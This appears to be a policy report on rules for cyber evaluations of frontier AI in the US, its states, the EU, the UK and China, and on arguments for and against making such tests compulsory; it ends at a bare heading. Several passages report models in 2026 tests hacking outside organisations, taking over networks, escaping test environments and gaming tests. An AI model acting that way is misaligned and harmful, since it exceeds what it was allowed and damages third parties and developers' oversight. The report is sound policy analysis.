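The United States also has an older channel for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, evaluates models under agreements with individual developers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The standards agency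 already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, although the Congressional Research Service noted that these did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Under the June order, the standards agency has only a consulting role.

### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

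*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including their cyber risks. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

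Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, a commitment that bears directly on the summer's incidents. But none of the four layers specifies a hacking test or a score that should delay a release. An auditor could find that a company's controls work as designed without running its own cyber evaluation.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to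 review compliance.

These deadlines are for setting up a system of checks, and Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet every published date, yet have no findings for a long time. The pledges also remain voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms in much the same way.

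Stricter rules could still follow. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks, including cybersecurity and "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. It had already told companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

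### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish information about their risk assessments but does not prescribe a test. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do if it could. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

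The law can indirectly make tests compulsory, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework to run a cyber evaluation before every major release, skipping one could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that promises less therefore has fewer obligations. The state attorney general enforces the law, but the developer decides which tests to run and what counts as a bad result.

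SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely directs the attack and the model does the technical work, the attack might fall outside the definition, although cyber evaluations often aim to measure that kind of help.

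New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have made developers keep detailed records of their safety tests and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, which also requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose their tests. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

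Both laws also face federal hostility. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state regulation of AI, as Ropes & Gray recount.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the clearest legal duty to test. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider, usually the developer, must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must then assess and reduce any systemic risks it finds.

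The Act's introductory recitals include offensive cyber capabilities among the risks, but Article 55 does not mention hacking. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, makes "cyber offence" one of four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess. Its definition is considerably broader than California's. It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and extends to models that make such attacks easier for unskilled people or more damaging in the hands of skilled ones.

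The Code also requires signatories, when testing a model, to try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, which affects the choice of scaffold and token budget. They must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a reasonable search finds nobody suitable. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it must show by other means that it meets Article 55.

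A signatory normally sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the EU market. The public may get only a summary. The model doesn't need the office's approval first, and there is no official pass mark for cyber ability. Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk in advance and promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them.

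If the Commission disagrees, it can demand documents, carry out its own evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied since August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. The EU has the strongest powers of any government discussed here, but at the start of December 2026 it had been able to fine these providers for only four months.

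### The United Kingdom and China

No UK law requires developers to submit frontier models for cyber evaluation. AISI depends on developers to give it access, which they often do before release and sometimes with the filters off. Levi and colleagues still consider its role in testing more institutionalised than the American framework. AISI has also published far more about its results than the US government has about its classified tests.

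In Britain, a bad evaluation result has no automatic consequence. AISI can tell the developer and warn ministers, and the NCSC can advise organisations to improve their defences, as it did after Zero Energy. Neither body can use a score to block a release. The arrangement has produced some of the best public evidence about AI cyber ability, but it depends on companies continuing to cooperate when the findings are inconvenient.

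China has compulsory tests, but they focus on content. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how to check training data and the model's answers, mostly for content risks such as political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Regulators can refuse registration or order a company to suspend a service.

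Neither the rules nor the standard requires a developer to measure how well a model can break into computers, so a Chinese model could pass the compulsory assessment without being tested on a single capture-the-flag task. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers the use of AI in cyberattacks, but it is only guidance.

### Whether any rule covers the safety of the test

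None of these arrangements includes published rules on whether a test environment may have internet access, how the prompt should define scope, who must watch a run, or when they must stop it. The failures in 2026 involved these matters.

The accord comes closest. Its December timetable includes controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A sensible company would apply such controls to its cyber evaluations, and an auditor could ask to see them. But each company will write its own minimum standards. The signatories are all companies, and neither Irregular nor AISI is among them, although faults in their test environments contributed to most of the known incidents. The accord could influence Irregular only if its customers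 put the same controls into their contracts with it.

Executive Order 14409's protections for the testing period cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of disloyal staff. They protect the developer's secrets and make theft of the model less likely. A locked room with detailed access logs would also make it somewhat less likely that a model escapes, but the models in AISI's test reached outsiders without escaping.

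The EU's AI Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Testing "in real world conditions" is not excluded, but the Act uses that phrase for trials outside a laboratory or simulation, so it probably does not cover a simulated exercise that reaches a real company by mistake. The Code's security measures include sandboxes, mainly to prevent people from stealing the model or the model from copying itself out. These measures would help contain a hacking test, but they do not set rules for running one.

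California's law requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. This requirement could cover a dangerous evaluation. But none of the 2026 incidents came close to the law's threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply without addressing accidents like these. China's 2023 rules exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so the rules don't apply to most internal tests.

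In Britain, AISI tightened its own procedures after July, and it could loosen them again without a change in the law. Ordinary computer crime and negligence law still applies to evaluators in all these places, but mostly takes effect after someone has suffered harm.

| Rule | Who tests, and for what | When | Who sees the result | After a bad result | Rules for a safe test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
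| US: Executive Order 14409 | Government, if the developer volunteers; cyber ability | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Government; developers "as appropriate" | "Covered" label; no set penalty | Mainly protect the model and trade secrets |
| US: White House Accord | Six companies monitor risks, including cyber; auditors check the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; standards by 31 January 2027 | Company board committee | Company should fix the problem | General pledge against unintended hacking |
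| California: SB 53 | No set test; large developers follow their own frameworks | Report due at release | Public gets a summary | Depends on the framework; fines for breaking it | None specific to cyber tests |
| New York: RAISE Act | No set test; similar to California | From 1 January 2027 | State office and public | Similar to California | None specific to cyber tests |
| EU: AI Act and Code | Provider, with outside evaluators under the Code; systemic risks, including cyber offence | Before release and afterwards | AI Office; public may get a summary | Commission can order changes, restrict the model or fine | Sandboxes, mainly to prevent theft and self-copying |
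| UK: voluntary access | AISI; cyber and other security risks | Often before release | Developer and government; AISI publishes some results | Advice and warnings | AISI's own procedures |
| China: generative AI rules | Provider of a public service; mainly content | Before public launch | Regulators | Refusal or suspension | None for cyber tests |

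## The case for making cyber evaluations compulsory

The European Union already requires developers to test their most powerful models for dangers including hacking. Supporters of a similar requirement in the United States start by pointing out that developers decide how thoroughly to test their models, but other people suffer most of the damage if the testing is inadequate.

### Who wants a mandate

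Morgan Plummer, vice-president of policy at the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), made the most specific demand. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026, Plummer told lawmakers to make companies "test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Plummer also wanted companies to report serious incidents to federal regulators and give independent evaluators enough access to check that safeguards work. Congress could impose any of these duties without the others, and some of the bills discussed below would do roughly that.

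Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a broader law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted frontier models to be tested rigorously, as cars, aircraft and drugs are. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the industry's overall pace. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), the testing element calls for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". The testing element names cybersecurity as one of the risks to test for.

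Amodei would also let the government block a developer from training a dangerous model or using it internally. Plummer's proposed duty would begin only when a developer is preparing to release a model. It would not have covered the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a milder request in a 13 October letter to the head of the White House's AI task force and the president's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, they wanted CAISI (which the administration has renamed CAISSI), the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models for serious security risks, with help from qualified outside firms. These testing requests concern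 the government's own capacity, which it can build without obliging any developer to use it. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, nevertheless presented the letter as a call to mandate federal standards and independent testing.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had turned to Congress a week earlier. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her principles for legislation. Her party takes control of the Senate in January.

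### Outsiders bear the harm

A developer keeps the revenue from a new model, but if the model is used in a cyberattack, the victims pay for most of the damage. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because the decision-maker doesn't pay it. A company that counts only its own costs will test its models less than is best for society.

Supporters of a mandate often cite the summer's incidents. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter to Congress, argued that the lack of binding standards put people in unnecessary danger. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said, "No industry gets to police itself," and pointed to models that had broken out of test environments.

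The incidents are weaker evidence for a mandate than Jacobs implies. The companies were already running cyber evaluations when their models attacked outsiders, so a law that only required testing would have prevented none of the attacks. The incidents do show that developers took too little care over a risk to other people. OpenAI, for instance, resumed its evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its network. Such carelessness suggests, but does not prove, that a company might also test a model less thoroughly than it should before release.

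Developers pay for some of the harm their models cause, through lawsuits, lost customers and trouble with regulators. If the law made them pay for all of it, they would have a good reason to test without being told to. But such a law would work badly when victims can't trace an attack to a particular model, or when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a cyber evaluation costs $22 million, including the cost of delaying the release. There is a 5% chance that it reveals an ability that would cause $1 billion of harm, and acting on the warning would avoid 60% of that harm. The expected benefit to society is

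0.05 × 0.60 × $1 billion = $30 million.

The test costs $22 million and has an expected benefit of $30 million, so it leaves society $8 million better off. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its expected benefit is $3 million. Testing would leave it $19 million worse off, so it wouldn't test. Testing would be worthwhile for the developer only if it bore at least about 73% of the harm (22 ÷ 30).

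A model might also escape during the evaluation. If an escape would cause $500 million of damage, the $8 million social gain disappears once the chance of an escape passes 1.6% (8 ÷ 500). If it would cause $50 million of damage, the limit is 16%. These limits apply to the whole evaluation, which may take hundreds of runs. A 1-in-10,000 chance of escape on each run adds up to about 2% over 200 independent runs, which is too high if an escape would cause $500 million of damage. A mandate without containment rules could therefore leave society worse off.

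The $8 million gain is also sensitive to the other assumptions. If acting on the warning avoided only 40% of the harm, the expected benefit would be $20 million, less than the cost of the test. If the chance of finding the dangerous ability were 10%, the benefit would be $60 million. Nobody knows these numbers well for a real model. The tenfold gap between the $30 million and $3 million benefits is more reliable, because a developer that bears a tenth of the harm gets a tenth of the benefit from avoiding it.

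The example also assumes that somebody acts on a bad result. Doing so would avoid $600 million of harm but save the developer only $60 million. If holding the model back would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales, it would still prefer to release. So a duty to test may achieve little without a duty to fix what the test finds, or a government power to stop the release. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the related argument, about California's law, that a government that learns of an imminent catastrophe needs the legal authority to respond quickly.

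### Competition rewards skipping tests

Testing takes time, and a company that skips it can launch before its rivals. The rivals may then feel they have to cut their own tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives can spur such a "race to the bottom". A legal duty to test would impose the delay on every company it covers, so none could gain an advantage over the others by testing less.

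Amodei also gives some of the best evidence against this argument. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices attract recruits and its competitors then copy those practices. He considers the effect very strong. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that would make future models more capable. If companies accept delays like these for the sake of their reputation, they may also test their models without a law requiring it.

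Stanton quotes his reply that a single company could endanger everyone by not following the others. This is persuasive for cyberattacks, because criminals can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If five developers test carefully and a sixth doesn't, their testing does little to protect people from attacks that use the sixth developer's model.

It is harder to show that competition has led developers to skip tests. None of the known 2026 incidents involved a company that skipped a cyber evaluation to beat a rival. Competition is more likely to lead to shorter tests, smaller token budgets or less time to study the results, all of which outsiders would struggle to see. This supports requiring companies to disclose how they tested their models at least as much as it supports requiring them to test.

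LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI was also lobbying Congress in September for mandatory national safety requirements. This could be because OpenAI would accept a delay only if its rivals had to accept one, but it could also be because the company hoped to burden smaller competitors.

An American law would also not apply to some competitors. Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports to China, tighter security for models, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. His case for a mandate therefore depends partly on those controls keeping Chinese developers behind.

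### A common duty would make results comparable

Scores depend heavily on a test's set-up, so officials need to test two models in the same way to learn which is more dangerous. A law could require every developer to put its models through the same test.

Comparability is a weak argument for a mandate, because it comes from using a common method and not from the legal duty. The EU requires state-of-the-art evaluation but has set no standard hacking test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework. The framework gave much more detail on how federal law should override state laws than on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who should do the assessing.

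AISI has run models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same cyber range without any law requiring the companies to take part. A mandate would make such comparisons more complete, because a developer that expected an embarrassing score could no longer stay out. But a test written into a statute could quickly become useless, as CyBench did once a model had solved all of it, so a regulator would need the power to replace the test without new legislation.

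### Companies can withdraw voluntary access

Britain's testing and most of America's depend on developers' consent. In a September letter, ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

A developer has the most reason to refuse a test when it expects a bad result, so a voluntary system may miss the models that most need testing. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish harsh findings. There is little sign of this at AISI so far. It published the Zero Energy results and a detailed account of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models misbehaved in its July test, and it still had early access to OpenAI's models in November.

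Governments have been less dependable than the companies in this respect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described frontier AI regulation as established policy in the United States, where it rested partly on President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110. Belfield expected that companies would first share their own test results, independent bodies would then run tests, and regulators might eventually decide whether to authorise a release. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the federal government later returned to testing through voluntary agreements.

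A statute would be harder to undo because Congress would have to vote to repeal it. It could still fail in practice if the government didn't pay for enough people to run the tests or check the results, so the capacity that Cantwell and Rounds asked for would matter more under a mandate than it does now.

### The proposals in Congress and elsewhere

Under three bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

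The sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November and had a discussion draft by early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a minimum standard that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before a system is widely used.

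Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to run the evaluations. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to amend the original bill in response to the Hugging Face attack. His amendment would have addressed containment, which a testing requirement does not cover.

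Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate bipartisan bill in September. LaCasse, citing Semafor, reported that they might introduce it within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models and give AI firms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. A duty of care could push developers to test without explicitly requiring it, because a company that skipped a standard test would struggle to show that it had been careful. Hashim and colleagues did not include the senators' proposal among the three serious bills available on 4 December.

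Amodei's plan, a set of principles, is tougher than a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have required periodic evaluations by organisations registered with the Commerce Department, and would have let developers pay those organisations. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had agreed to revise the draft.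 In November Amodei wrote of blocking any model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", a standard that would give officials much more discretion.

Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation is closer to a duty to give evaluators access than a duty to test. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, calls it a requirement for independent evaluation, but describes the obligation as "allowing" such evaluation and reporting incidents quickly. If that wording is right, a developer would have to let an evaluator in but might not have to arrange a test if no evaluator came forward. Mills also reports that the proposal doesn't specify test methods.

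| Proposal | Main duty | Who tests | Power to block a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Testing before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | Yes | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Yes | Revised House bill, without its former Republican co-lead |
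| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks | Duty of care | Not public | Yes, in the September draft | No law passed |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessment, testing and access for evaluators | Government or licensed organisations | Yes | Principles only |
| Australia's AI Standards legislation | Access for evaluators and notification of incidents | Independent evaluators | None reported | Not passed as of November |

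Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters would need many Republican votes. Some Republicans seem interested. Seven of the 26 founders of a House group that wants bipartisan safety legislation are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

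Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. At the doubling rate that AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can handle would grow about 14-fold before the duty to test began.

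## The case for voluntary testing and existing law

Opponents of a mandate also worry that Congress moves slowly, but they conclude that testing should stay voluntary. At the hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how effective a rule could be if it took two or three years to develop. By then, he said, the technology "will probably look entirely different", Johnson reported for CyberScoop. On this view, developers should volunteer their models for testing, and agencies and courts should apply existing law when something goes wrong.

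### What opponents object to

*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the fact sheet for Executive Order 14409, argues that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". Trump's main worry was China. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 21 May he cancelled a ceremony to sign an earlier version of the order, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. When he signed the final version, the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

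Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, cite a Politico report that the White House withdrew a May draft after David Sacks urged Trump to reconsider. Sacks was Trump's AI czar until March and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. The 90-day review in the draft was voluntary, so compulsion can't have been the only objection.

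Some opponents reject any new duty, while others mainly object to requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. House Speaker Mike Johnson is closer to the first group. He believes AI companies, not Congress, are responsible for making their models safe, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). Sacks sometimes sounds similar, as when he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). But when Anthropic's draft bill circulated in October, he wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

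A law that required testing and reporting but gave the government no power to block a release would avoid the objection to prior approval. Plummer asked for something close to this at the hearing. The main bills in Congress would also let the government block a model, so they attract both kinds of opponent.

Views on whether to require testing do not split neatly along party lines. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would require developers to join an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, supported having the NSA evaluate models through voluntary partnerships.

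### Existing law and reasonable care

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told the hearing that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions". In his view, the companies' staff built the test environments, gave the agents their access and goals, and were in charge during the tests. He said the law can require them to do this work "with reasonable care" and hold them responsible if they don't. He wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where he was once chief technologist, to make more use of its power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

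The summer's events support Chilson's argument about how companies ran their tests, but it is less helpful on whether they should have to test at all. If a criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital, a court might ask whether the developer was careless to release it. The answer would depend partly on what the developer knew about the model's hacking ability, so reasonable care might require a cyber evaluation. But a court would probably say so only after an attack.

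White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Chilson would consider "a clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks" if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm. Chilson therefore disagrees with Plummer mainly about whether current law has already failed.

Burlison wanted to know where existing laws fall short before writing new ones. One possible gap is in the federal hacking statute, which requires criminal intent and so fits poorly when no person asked the model to break in. Another is in incident reporting. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the hearing that the government may get only a narrow view of attacks on private companies unless it implements the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Opponents of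 new legislation can fairly point out that the government hasn't made full use of existing law, but the act is not much of a substitute for new legislation until it is put into effect.

Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from 9 December the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove carelessness. The EU also requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, so it evidently doesn't see liability as a replacement for testing.

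### Tests written into law

Burlison's point about delay is strong. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in two years and 200-fold in three. A test that was hard when a bill was drafted could be trivial by the time the law took effect.

But Congress could require testing and let an agency choose and update the test. Agencies met the 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Updating a mandatory test would probably take longer than 60 days, because binding federal rules usually go through public comment, but it should take much less time than passing a new law for each generation of models.

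Compulsory tests may also encourage developers to do only the minimum. A developer that only has to show it ran a test has little reason to use a large token budget, and a test with a smaller budget can understate what the model can do. If the developer knows the tasks in advance, it can also tune the model or the set-up to get the result it wants. Familiar tasks can give misleading results even if nobody is trying to cheat. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on the version without historical flaws.

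Voluntary tests have the same problem. An evaluator can reduce it by keeping its targets secret and replacing them often. A law can also require a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities, as the EU's Code does. Such a requirement is harder to game than a fixed list of tasks, but it is also vaguer, so companies would spend more on lawyers and be less sure that they had complied.

### Who can afford the rules

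On 30 November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which usually means an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summarise his complaint as being that large companies can afford the rules but startups can't. Sacks wrote that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

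He is right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. The hypothetical $22 million evaluation from the previous section would equal 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion and 44% for a startup that brings in $50 million.

But much of the cost depends on who builds the test. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so a dozen runs at that price would cost about $2,000. Building that range took AISI and SpecterOps five months. If a public body built ranges and let every developer use them, a small company would mainly pay for staff time and any delay to its release.

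A law can also exempt small companies, as California's does by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Sacks objected to Anthropic's draft partly because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, which he predicted would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. His objection is an argument for a better threshold. But an exemption could leave out smaller models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about these, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

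Anthropic and OpenAI may well gain from rules that burden their competitors, but this doesn't show that the rules are bad. Amodei replies to critics who favour voluntary action that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Noah (2026) sensibly argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* that the government should regulate AI but shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

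### Delay and defenders

A model that can find flaws for criminals can also find them for the companies that need to fix them. The White House therefore wants "the best and safest tech" to reach users quickly. Sam Rubin of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told the December hearing that human defenders alone cannot handle the volume and speed of the data. Delaying a release does the most harm when attackers already have a comparable model from another source, because the delay then holds back only defenders.

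Developers can reduce this harm by giving defenders a model before the public gets it. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and on 2 June it said it had given another 150 organisations access. A mandate could allow such early access while testing continued.

The voluntary framework itself can make defenders wait for a model, because the government may have it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. Agencies could use that time to strengthen their own defences, but a bank or a software company would not yet have access.

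A few weeks' delay may not be the biggest obstacle for many organisations. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, quotes the researcher Jam Kraprayoon, who argues that hospitals and others with small security teams need practical tools and help, and that a powerful model alone won't make them safer. Rubin also said that too few organisations had adopted AI for defence. Delay mainly harms defenders with the staff to use a new model straight away.

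### Candour and the summer's disclosures

Developers may tell a voluntary partner things they would hide from a regulator that could fine them. They have given AISI early access to models and switched off filters for its tests. If the law required them to cooperate, they might supply the minimum and have lawyers check every answer.

The disclosures of July and August are some of the best evidence for this argument. OpenAI made its first statement ten days after its agents broke into Hugging Face. That statement led Anthropic to search its own records and, nine days later, report three incidents. In September Anthropic publicly withdrew part of its explanation, which a company expecting a penalty might not have done.

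Voluntary disclosure was less effective at producing a complete record. Google's incident took about four months to become public and Anthropic's earliest took about eight, while Irregular gave no overall count. Nobody outside the industry can tell whether other developers found incidents and didn't disclose them or never looked for any.

Legal duties also might not end this openness. The EU's duty to evaluate has applied since August 2025, and developers have continued to give AISI early access. This is only modest evidence, since AISI doesn't enforce EU law and the Commission could not fine these companies until August 2026. A legislature worried about candour could require companies to report accidents but limit how far those reports can be used to punish them.

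### Who has taken part

The leading American developers have agreed to a good deal of voluntary testing. Five of them have agreements with CAISI, and AISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their general release. Meta was not one of the five, but it accepted the White House framework in August.

The amount of testing done under that framework is much harder to establish. When the administration finished the framework, officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The NSA's deputy director later said the agency wanted access to "all" models, which suggests that it didn't have all of them yet. A company could also have refused without the refusal being reported.

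A developer can also take part but limit what the evaluator learns. Theo Bearman, another researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, warned that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. He wanted the framework to set clear expectations for how companies should act on the findings before releasing a model more widely.

Companies have reasons to hesitate. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms protecting their intellectual property before handing over a model, because the order left the details to negotiation. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts that the exchange offered developers enough to make the scheme effective.

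### Pressure behind the request

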